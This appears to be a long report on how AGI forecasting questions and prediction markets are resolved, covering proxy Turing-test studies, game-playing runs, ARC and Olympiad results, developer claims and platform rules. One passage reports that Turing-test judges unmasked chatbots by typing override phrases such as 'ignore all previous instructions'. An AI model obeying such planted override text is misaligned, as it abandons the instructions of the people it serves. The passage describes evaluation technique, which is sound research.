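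People who forecast the outcome mostly assume that the test will happen. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is a Metaculus question on the wager. On Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the market's creator told traders that the foundation would arrange a Turing test and that no other test would count. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it does not commit the foundation. Traders on the other Manifold market suggested that Kapor or Kurzweil might concede. Kapor could do so if he became convinced that a machine could pass, even if none had taken the test.

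## When can other evidence stand in for the missing test?

Nobody appears to have run the two-hour test, but researchers and hobbyists keep publishing results from tests similar to those the two AGI questions require. A result from another test is *proxy evidence* when it is used in place of a result from the required one. The wording of both questions leaves room for proxy evidence but doesn't specify how similar the other test must be.

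### What the wording lets in

The general question accepts a Turing test that is "sufficiently similar" to the two-hour one, but doesn't list the features that must match. A one-hour test with pictures and recordings is shorter, and the text-only test of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager lacks the pictures and recordings. A forecaster could argue for or against accepting either. The assembly item allows "the equivalent of" the model Ferrari, but doesn't specify whether another kit must match it in number of parts, in the delicacy of the work, or only in being a model car.

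In the weakly general question, a "comparable data set" can replace Winogrande if people score at least 90% on it. Of these phrases, only this one has a numerical test for what counts as equivalent, and there is still no rule on whether the system may have seen the puzzles in training. The Atari item caps practice at the "equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play but gives no method for converting a computer's play into hours.

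Metaculus' administrators narrowed the item on the Loebner Silver Prize in an early clarification. They noted that judges at past contests had tested the programs with Winograd schemas, and concluded that the item calls for "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges".

For the other phrases, the purpose of requiring similarity is to find out whether a system would pass the named test. Passing a substitute therefore settles the question if the substitute is at least as hard as the named test in every relevant respect. A respect is relevant if relaxing it could let through a system that would otherwise fail. A three-hour test with expert judges, pictures and sound would settle the two-hour item. If a substitute is easier in even one relevant respect, passing it only raises the probability that the system would pass the named test, even if the substitute is harder overall.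 For example, a system that solves typed olympiad problems hasn't shown that it can read a diagram from an image of an SAT page.

### Five minutes, then fifteen

The best-known proxy for the conversation tests is the UC San Diego study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. It first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test.

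The participants in the original study were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. A judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, in messages of up to 300 characters, and had to pick the human after at most five minutes. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human contestant, with no feedback between rounds. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

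The best-performing models were prompted to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, even though it was still told it was taking a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human.

For the replication, 205 online workers played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

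| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The study gives a far more precise success rate than the silver-medal format, in which four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes. If GPT-5 kept its 59% success rate in a Loebner final, it would fool at least two of the four judges 81% of the time. But the study's longest games were ten minutes shorter than a Loebner round, and nobody selected its judges for their knowledge of AI. The study does not meet the item as the administrators read it.

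ELIZA's results give a rough idea of how much the judges matter. It won 17% of its 15-minute games. At the 2011 Loebner contest, the judges identified the machine in all 16 of their pairings. If those programs had been only as convincing as ELIZA, and the judges only as good at spotting a machine as the online workers, that would have happened about one time in 20. The contest judges were therefore probably harder to fool. But part of ELIZA's success depended on what people now expect of AI. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked it as the human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be the kind of AI they knew.

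The study did not find that judges who knew more about language models were more accurate. That is some evidence that expertise matters little, but the judges were students and online workers who reported their own knowledge. Technique seemed to matter more. Judges did best when they typed something strange or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, and in 61% of games they made small talk. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who used these techniques may have been better judges to begin with. A prepared judge at an adversarial test would presumably try all of these techniques.

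The general question's test differs even more, since it lasts eight times as long as the replication. It is unclear how much the extra time alone would change the results. Llama 3.1 took both versions with the same prompt, and its success with online workers fell by nine points, which could be chance. Among the five-minute games, judges were better at spotting Llama 3.1 in those that lasted longer, but length had no clear effect across all the systems. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real group discussions from AI-written ones, found no significant effect of length, and neither did *Human or Machine?* for recorded speech. All these comparisons involve short exchanges, so they are a poor guide to the second hour of a conversation.

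### How much a short test can tell

To illustrate how a forecaster should use a result like this, suppose that 100 of 200 models would pass the two-hour test and 100 would fail it. A forecaster who knows nothing else about one of these models should give it a 50% chance of passing. Now all 200 take a short test. Of the models that would pass the two-hour test, 95 pass the short one, but so do 60 of the others. Of the 155 models that pass the short test, 95, or 61%, would pass the two-hour test. A pass on the short test should therefore raise the forecaster's estimate from 50% to 61%.

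In general, if *q* is the starting probability that a system would pass the long test, *a* is the pass rate on the short test among systems that would pass the long one, and *b* is the pass rate among those that would not, the probability after a pass on the short test is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*). The result depends heavily on *b*, so the table varies it while keeping *q* at 50% and *a* at 95%.

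| Unqualified systems that pass the substitute | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 0% | 100% | 5% |

A pass settles the question only in the last row, where the substitute is at least as hard as the required test in every relevant respect. In the first row, where the substitute is easier, a failure is much more informative than a pass, so an easy test is more useful for ruling systems out than for ruling them in.

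A second pass on the short test is weaker evidence than the first, because a model that fools students with slang once will probably fool the next group for the same reason. Two passes would raise the forecaster's probability to 71% if the results were independent given the model's ability, so the actual probability would be lower. A test with a different weakness, such as a short one with expert judges, would add more evidence than a repeat.

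Nobody can yet replace the 60% with a measured value, because no model appears to have taken both kinds of test. Someone who thinks five minutes of small talk exposes most weak imitators will choose a much lower figure and treat the UC San Diego result as close to decisive, while someone who thinks it exposes hardly any will barely change their estimate in response to that result.

### Playing with the clock stopped

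In September 2026, Joey Krug published a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. The run stopped at level 3, and the game paused whenever the model was reasoning. Krug was right to doubt that the run met the question's detailed criteria, although the pauses are probably not the biggest problem.

The item requires the system to explore all 24 rooms, which AI researchers usually take to mean the rooms of the first level. Astra had got past that level, but a player can do so without visiting every room. Someone would have to go through the recording and count the rooms Astra visited.

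The limit of 100 hours is easier to meet. The item is about learning the game, so the limit is most naturally read as a cap on practice. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, and a paused game uses none of them. Research programs that play Atari games also normally use an emulator that waits for their next move. A skeptic can reply that "real-time" play means the game keeps running while the player thinks, and that the item requires "standard controls", which don't include a pause button on an Atari joystick.

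In a similar run, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal*. The full recordings last about 24 hours, or about two hours without the pauses. Both figures are far below 100 hours, so for a run like this one, the dispute over pausing is mainly about whether the game must run continuously rather than how many hours count.

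The *Portal* run would, however, fail a requirement of "just visual inputs", because CozyBlaze's software sent Astra information about the character's position as well as screenshots. Krug's run would fail for the same reason if his software supplied coordinates or a map. A viewer can't rule that out from the video, so anyone who wants a run to count should also publish the code, as CozyBlaze did. Written guides are arguably not visual input either, and Astra has presumably read descriptions of a game this old, which would give it a head start that no limit on playing time can remove.

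The software around a model can greatly affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that let it carry forward notes of its choice and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra could learn an old Atari game, but it is still proxy evidence, because turn-based puzzles don't test timing and a badly timed jump in *Montezuma's Revenge* is fatal.

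A repeat of Krug's run could settle the item. The software would send the model only images of the screen, and would record each room the model entered and how long the game had been running. If the model got through one run with pauses and one without, that would answer the objection about real time.

### Three tests, three models

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on X in February 2026 that only the Atari game requirement in the weakly general question had not been met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported that he repeated the tally in March.

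This is a reasonable rough account of what language models have achieved, but it doesn't amount to meeting three-quarters of the criteria, because the question requires a single system to pass them all. GPT-3, for example, accepted only text, so it could not have taken the SAT from images of the pages. It's also doubtful that GPT-3 passed the Winogrande item, which requires 90%, because OpenAI's published score for it was below 80%.

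Astra can inherit all three credits from the older models only if each earlier result met its item and Astra, as a single system, does at least as well on each test under the same conditions. It must also satisfy any restriction on how OpenAI built it. Being newer does not guarantee that Astra meets these conditions, and it may make the last one harder to meet, because a later, larger collection of training text is more likely to exceed the SAT item's limit on past exams.

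The assumption that newer models are better is fairly safe for pronoun puzzles and school mathematics. It is much weaker for the Turing test, where crediting a newer model with an older one's results matters most. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won 21% of its games, against ELIZA's 23%. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with online workers, against 76% for GPT-4.5. The longer format of GPT-5's games may explain part of that gap, since Llama 3.1's win rate also fell, and the rest is small enough to be chance. Still, the comparison is no evidence that the newer model was a better imitator. A developer could even make a model worse at this test on purpose, by training it to admit that it is an AI.

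It would be simpler to give the missing tests to a model that already has credit for one of the four. That is probably no longer possible for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI has deprecated it. A current model would have to take all four tests, but this would at least avoid any argument about whether an earlier model's credits carry over.

### Accepting a substitute or insisting on the test

People who want to accept substitutes can point out that the question's text includes the words "sufficiently similar" and "comparable", so refusing every substitute would also break its terms. The named tests also have faults. A Loebner final has only four judges, so its result depends heavily on luck, and hundreds of games with ordinary judges may measure imitation better. Readers also learn little about machines if a question can be resolved only by a test that nobody intends to hold.

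People who insist on the named test can cite the same text. On a prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet No because of the requirements for a unified system and for *Montezuma's Revenge*. An administrator who waived those conditions would shift points from forecasters who, like this trader, had read and allowed for them to people who had ignored them. The market was looser than the Metaculus question because it required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived. Another trader declined to bet on those terms, arguing that industry experts are biased.

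Small doubts about substitute tests also add up. Suppose a system has passed a substitute for each of the four tests, and each substitute leaves an 80% chance that it would pass the real one. If these chances were independent, the system would have only a 41% chance of passing all four real tests. A system that passes one test is usually more likely to pass the others, so the true figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 80%. Enthusiasts are also more likely to publish successful runs than failed ones.

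The case for accepting other evidence depends partly on how much the named test costs. At list prices, the *Portal* run would have cost $571. A properly recorded attempt at *Montezuma's Revenge* should be affordable for a hobbyist, so there is little reason to accept weaker evidence. The same is true of the SAT, apart from the limit on exams in the training data. The conversation test is expensive enough to justify a substitute, but not one with unprepared judges. For the silver-medal item, Jones and Bergen's design would mainly need longer games and better-prepared judges.

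## What counts when only the developer can run the test?

A hobbyist can film an attempt at *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a university can recruit judges for a conversation test, but neither can inspect a company's training data. Most leading AI models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Outsiders see only what they send to the model and what it returns, and several criteria in the two AGI questions depend on information beyond that.

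| What a developer can keep private | Where it matters in the two questions |
|---|---|
| Training data | The SAT item's limit of fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Unreleased versions | Every item, because someone must publicly describe the system but nobody has to release it |
| Software around the model | The requirement for a single unified system, and the Atari item's "just visual inputs" |
| Failed attempts | The word "reliably" in both conversation tests, the first-answer-only rule for APPS, and the 100 hours of Atari play |

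Failed attempts are probably the hardest of these to handle, because outsiders can't tell that any are missing. Suppose a system passes a test one time in ten. A developer who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one pass, and can publish only a successful attempt. The word "reliably" should rule this system out, but only the developer knows about the other attempts.

The software behind Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 preserved what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state", so even the testers, who could count Astra's moves, couldn't read everything it carried over from one move to the next. With the standard software, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, so a score means little unless the developer reports how it ran the model.

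### An 85% score from a model nobody could buy

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of colored-grid puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois* (2024) opened on 24 July 2024 and drew only four forecasters. Their median was 8 July 2026, with the middle half of the probability between June 2025 and March 2028. The question resolved as 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. Metaculus credits the question to a user community on the site and dates the ruling to two days after the announcement.

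ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the nonprofit behind the benchmark, rather than OpenAI, tested o3 and did so, "at OpenAI's direction", at two levels of compute.

| Puzzles | Six samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The semi-private puzzles are the better evidence because ARC Prize keeps them unpublished to detect models that have memorized answers. On those puzzles, o3 scored above 85% only in the larger run, which used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one and far exceeded the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit. At prices listed later, the larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people.

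The Metaculus title mentions no spending limit, so 20 December is a reasonable answer. The o3 announcement did not satisfy Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which had a spending limit of roughly $10,000, and the answer for 1 January 2025 resolved as No. A third question, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, required 85% on a private set that was not part of the o3 tests, so the announcement had no direct bearing on it.

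A spending limit is also hard to apply to a model that has no price, as the creator of the $10,000 market admitted in its description. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives a cost of $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's revised table lists the same run at $66,772, apparently using an interim price. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize now says it uses, the run would cost about $8,900. Two of these figures are within the limit and one is far above it. The discrepancy didn't affect the market because the run scored 82.8%, below the market's threshold. If the run had scored 86%, the resolution would have depended on what OpenAI might have charged for a model it wasn't selling.

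OpenAI never put the tested version on general sale. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power for each answer. It scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize declined to give it an official score. Of the answers it returned, 82% were correct, but it tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

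Customers therefore could not repeat the result that resolved the question. The result still deserves to count, because an outside organization ran the test on unpublished puzzles. However, ARC Prize couldn't establish how much of the score came from practice. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles but gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. This uncertainty would have mattered a great deal under a rule like the SAT item's.

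### Two gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI model had reached the gold-medal score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Both models solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the companies' statements.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
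|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | Three former medalists, who had to agree | The contest's own coordinators |
| Confirmation from the contest | None | Its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score |
| Preparation and help disclosed | General training on mathematics; no tools or internet in the exam | Solutions to earlier problems, plus general hints on approaching IMO problems |
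| Availability | No release planned for several months | Trusted testers first, then paying subscribers |

DeepMind's score is better verified than OpenAI's, but the difference is smaller than it looks because OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could grade them again. One of the contest's graders was more concerned about the prompts in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. If the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere, the coordinator would "basically just instantly call that 'cheating'".

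Official grading doesn't remove that concern. In a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods or the amount of computing used, or confirm whether humans had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) also reported caution among mathematicians about both companies' lack of transparency.

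The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the conditions matter by imagining a team of students whose leader might give them days instead of hours, rewrite the questions, let all six work together or submit only the best of their solutions. With this help, students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could win gold. If none of their solutions was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had entered. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results unless the competitors had disclosed their methods beforehand.

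*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of this help. This is good reason to believe the models were strong at mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, which makes both claims easier to believe. But a forecasting question may impose a time limit or restrict the training data, and a resolver can't infer from a model's general strength that the developer kept to those conditions.

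### How the markets treated the medals

On Manifold, the Mathematical Olympiad answer in *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had resolved Yes by 22 July, within days of the announcements. The same results counted differently for questions that required an open or publicly accessible model.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* required a result that outsiders could get from a model they could already use. The market's creator defended a No by citing MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open, with 296 forecasters and an estimate of 15 August 2026.

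Traders had about $1 million at stake in a market on the real-money site Polymarket. According to its opening sentence, the market would resolve Yes if "any AI" won gold by the end of 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the trading, shows that the market relied on two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. AIMO Prize rules require entrants to follow a public sharing protocol and compete in an approved contest, so neither company's announcement won that prize. In the last recorded trades, No sold for about 99.9 cents on the dollar. Struct's *Nothing Ever Happens* reproduces a separate Polymarket market that began on 19 September 2025 and still listed an AI gold medal among the events that could happen by December.

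The forecasters Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had anticipated this problem. In their debate about AI and the IMO, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold by 2025 and Christiano gave 8%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Yudkowsky, who was annoyed to find that the Grand Challenge required an open-source system. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast to be about whether the technical capability would exist. In this report's terms, he forecast the capability date and declined to forecast the demonstration date.

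The Manifold market let either man settle the matter by acknowledging that an AI had succeeded. It stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, according to a copy from Manifold, and it is unclear how it resolved. One trader on Manifold had worried that a company would train on the new problems and then claim to have "filtered out" the contest from its data, "as if this was possible to do reliably". *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* copied Metaculus' conditions but avoided the open-source problem by dropping that requirement.

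Dropping the requirement for an open model makes a question easier to resolve, but resolvers must rely more on the developer's word. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed closed models, provided they had no internet access, kept to the human time limit and had not been trained on the problems. If the model were unreleased, outsiders would have to take the developer's word that it met all three conditions. The two AGI questions don't require an open model either, so their resolvers could face the same problem.

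### Was "the AGI era" a developer statement?

Both AGI questions also accept a developer's statement in place of a test result if the statement is "confident" and "credible". OpenAI came closer than it had before to making such a statement in September 2026, when its president, Greg Brockman, introduced Astra to reporters.

Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that when reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He added that he personally thought it did. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him from an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a more tentative remark about how people might one day date the creation of AGI: "I think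 it might be about this model."

Brockman can reasonably count as one of the developers, and Astra is an existing system. His confidence is debatable, since he gave a personal opinion and hedged it. The decisive problem is that he didn't mention the criteria. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so even a formal announcement under that definition wouldn't establish whether the system could pass the listed tests.

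Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". His claim is even further from a developer statement because Nvidia didn't develop Astra. The AGI Society, an association with its own research conference and journal, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The society's comparison also shows that, for some items, there is little evidence to support a statement about Astra. It set Astra's published results beside tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, it lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from older models. The society found that several other proposed dimensions had not been tested on Astra directly. It also noted that OpenAI credited its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics to a different, more capable internal model, while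 Astra helped to formalize and check the proof. Under a single-system rule, that result doesn't count as Astra's.

Outside testers did not make OpenAI's claim more credible. ARC Prize, on whose benchmark Astra had scored near the maximum, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026). Both Metaculus questions were still open more than seven weeks after the briefing, so the administrators may have read Brockman's remarks the same way.

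Remarks like these are more likely to affect markets on whether a company will *announce* AGI, because those markets need no list of tests. It is unclear whether traders disputed any of them over Brockman's words. A sidebar on Manifold once listed a market on whether a major lab would "officially declare AGI" before the end of 2025, at 6%. Under the same wording a year later, traders arguing for YES could cite the president of OpenAI speaking at a press briefing, while those arguing for NO could cite the company's launch page, which, as Goldstuck pointed out, does not declare that Astra is AGI. The argument for NO is stronger if "officially" requires more than an executive's spoken remark.

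### When developers stop publishing a score

The general question's programming item requires 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights results from FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and a security benchmark called ExploitBench, but not from APPS. It is unclear whether anyone has published an APPS score for another frontier model from 2026.

The absence of a result is probably weak evidence about Astra's ability, since developers prefer to advertise harder benchmarks. But an administrator can't count "probably above 90%" as a demonstration, and Astra's results on other programming tests are only indirect evidence of how it would score on this one.

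The missing APPS result is the easiest to supply, because an outsider could run the test on a released model, publish the answers and let others check the scoring. The first-answer-only rule is harder to check. In the o3 tests, the high score came from 1,024 samples per puzzle. A product could also generate many programs without saying so and show the customer only the best one as its first answer. A strict resolver could object to that, but would need the developer's help to find out whether it had happened.

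An outsider can also test only the public version, which can be weaker than what the developer has in the laboratory, as the gap between the two versions of o3 shows. A poor result from the public version therefore would not prove that no qualifying system exists.

### How far to trust the developer

The case for accepting developer statements is that only developers have the facts. OpenAI knew how it had trained the tested version of o3, how many attempts its Olympiad model made and what its unreleased models could do. Developers sometimes volunteer facts that weaken their claims. OpenAI disclosed its use of the ARC training puzzles, and its researchers said that their model had failed to solve the sixth Olympiad problem. If resolvers refused all developer statements, some conditions could never be satisfied, even if the developer was honest.

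Developers choose what to disclose, and they benefit when people believe their products are a historic achievement. But claiming success isn't always in their interest. A trader in the Yudkowsky–Christiano market suggested that a company might keep an Olympiad-winning model secret if it thought powerful AI was close. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that no qualifying system exists.

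Suppose, using invented rates, that there is an even chance a developer's best system meets the criteria. If it does, the company says so 30% of the time. If it doesn't, the company still claims it does 3% of the time. A claim then raises the probability to 91%, while silence lowers it only to 42%. If the 3% rate were 15% instead, a claim would raise the probability to just 67%. This is why the credibility of a claim depends mostly on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false.

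How much confidence a developer's statement deserves depends on whether outsiders could check it. If OpenAI claimed that Astra scores 90% on APPS, customers could test the claim, and a false one would be embarrassing. But they could do almost nothing to check a claim that Astra's training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. If one statement made both claims, the first would deserve far more confidence than the second.

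## Who decides the outcome, and how much discretion do they have?

Only an administrator can resolve a public question on Metaculus, so a developer's statement or a recording of a game has no effect on the resolution until an administrator acts on it. Volunteer moderators review new questions and mediate arguments about old ones, but Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* gives them no authority to resolve questions.

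### What administrators can do about a missing test

Administrators can replace a defunct source because Metaculus assumes, unless the question's author stresses otherwise, that forecasters want to know the "true answer" and that the named source is just a convenient place to find it. Metaculus gives the example of a question about American COVID-19 deaths according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. If the CDC stopped publishing its count, administrators could use another reliable count.

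This works less well for tests. The deaths would have happened whether or not the CDC counted them, and other bodies would have records. If nobody runs a two-hour Turing test, there is no result for another source to report. Administrators would have to accept a different test that somebody had run, and forecasters would argue about whether it was equivalent. When the contest for the Loebner silver medal was discontinued, Metaculus resolved its question about the medal as Ambiguous instead of substituting another contest.

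Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open. Their main concern is fairness to people who forecast under the old meaning. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when a question is new, has conflicting criteria, or leaves something unspecified. The two AGI questions have been open for more than six years, so only the last two reasons could apply. Setting a minimum number of conversations for "reliably" would fill a gap in the text. Removing the Turing test because nobody runs it would be much harder to defend, since every forecaster could read that condition.

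If nobody mentions a flaw in the criteria while a question is open, Metaculus holds later complaints about it to a higher standard of evidence. Anyone who sees a problem therefore has a reason to raise it before the question closes.

Administrators may also change a resolution that turns out to have been wrong "given the information available at the time". Suppose they accept a developer's statement in 2028, but the system fails when a university runs the two-hour test in 2029. The 2028 ruling may have been reasonable on the evidence available then, so this rule doesn't clearly allow them to reverse it. The rules for Metaculus competitions are broader, letting the company decide all resolutions "at its sole discretion" and correct its errors later, normally without awarding the prizes again.

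None of these powers obliges Metaculus to run a test. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* (November 2024 copy), administrators will reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. The limit applies only to new questions, and both AGI questions would surely qualify for the exception. But it shows that Metaculus expects to resolve questions mostly by looking things up. A single trial under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager would take an estimated 144 person-hours, or 576 times the limit.

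### The committee of three

The general question explicitly assigns administrators only one judgment, whether a Turing test was well designed. It doesn't specify who judges whether another robot demonstration is "sufficiently similar" to assembling the model Ferrari, or whether a developer's statement is credible. Administrators presumably decide those points too, because only they can resolve the question.

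The resolution committee is harder to reconcile with the 2024 guidelines, under which authors should not give resolution authority to themselves or to other members of the community. Both AGI questions give votes to the author and two experts the author chooses. A moderator applying the checklist today would probably also object to the developer statement. The checklist advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones. Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" is an example.

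Metaculus has a newer arrangement that resembles the committee, called a *Resolution Council*. This is a person or group assigned to resolve a question that Metaculus thinks could be in the top 1% for impact. It is meant to make an ambiguous resolution less likely. The question's criteria identify who is on the council, and the question resolves on their authority. If the committees count as Resolution Councils, an administrator would only have to record their vote. Otherwise, administrators could argue that the final decision is still theirs. Searches found no statement from Metaculus on whether the committees count.

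The answer also affects what happens if the author is unavailable. Metaculus may replace a missing member of a Resolution Council, but the committee clauses name no substitute for the author, so nobody could choose the experts. Anthony, the listed author of the weakly general question, is probably Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre. If so, he should be easy to reach for now, but the question is scheduled to stay open until 2200, which could be more than a century after his death.

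A replacement would have a lot of influence. Suppose each expert is equally likely to vote for or against a system, independently of the other. The system then wins 75% of the time if the author votes for it, because it needs only one more vote, and 25% of the time if the author votes against it, because it needs both experts. The author has even more influence if the experts tend to share the author's views, which may happen when one person chooses them, even in good faith.

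For the general question, the text of Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* allows the committee to rule on proxy evidence, without any test. Although the title refers to a system being "devised, tested, and publicly announced", a developer statement can also resolve the question without a public test, so "tested" can't mean that somebody must have run all four tests in public. Committee members would still have to conclude that one system meets all the criteria, and conscientious experts would be reluctant to conclude that about a system that had never controlled a robot.

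Neither committee is known to have met. Both questions were still open in late October 2025, so administrators had not accepted a favorable ruling from either committee by then. A committee could have privately considered and rejected a system, because the criteria don't require it to publish a negative vote. They also don't specify who calls a meeting, and nothing obliges the members to hold one.

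### The criteria have changed

Forecasters may also be waiting for a test that no longer quite matches the one in the question, since copies of the criteria from different dates differ on two conditions.

| Question | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data (2020 text and March 2023 copy) | No such limit (a 2026 copy) |
| General AI | At least 75% on every MMLU task, and a 90% mean (Manifold's undated text) | A 90% mean only (copy of 15 March 2026) |

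Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the earliest text of the weakly general question, included the SAT limit. If the 2026 copy is complete, Metaculus removed the limit after March 2023. The change to the general question came before 15 March 2026, the date of Longterm Wiki's copy, but it is hard to say how long before. That question may also have been revised earlier, since it opened in August 2020 but the Manifold text refers to a "circa-2021" model car.

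Searches found no announcement or explanation of either change, so the reasons given here are guesses. The SAT limit was most likely dropped because outsiders couldn't check it. The 75% minimum may have been dropped because a few faulty questions in one subject can limit every system's score there.

A model that scored 91% on 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 60% on the last would average 90.5%, which meets the later text but not the earlier one. The later text also drops the SAT limit, so a developer's secrecy about its training data no longer matters for that item, and anyone with access to a model and some old exam papers can run the test.

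Both changes make the questions easier to satisfy, which is unfair to a forecaster who entered a late date because of the SAT limit and never updated it. The guidelines discourage such edits once a question is open, and Metaculus typically notes them in the question and its comments. In defense of the edits, the six years already forecast are only about 3% of each question's scheduled life, so changing a bad condition now does little harm to anyone's score compared with leaving it until 2200. I would find that defense more convincing if the reasons for the edits were easy to find.

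### How Manifold and Polymarket decide

Other platforms give the decision to different people.

| | Metaculus | Manifold | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Administrators | The market's creator | Whoever proposes an outcome, if nobody disputes it |
| Who decides a dispute | Administrators or a Resolution Council | The creator, or moderators if the creator is inactive | Token holders, by vote |
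| Unclear wording | A reasonable reading of the text, or no scores | The creator's reading | The text, then what traders would have understood at launch |
| Later correction | Administrators may re-resolve | Moderators correct only blatant errors | New information doesn't undo a proposal that was valid when made |

Manifold's rules limit when moderators can override a market's creator. Moderators may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, but they can only comment on one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has been inactive for two weeks and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on an outcome. If they can't agree, they resolve the market as N/A, which cancels it, though they may first wait a couple of months for the creator to reply.

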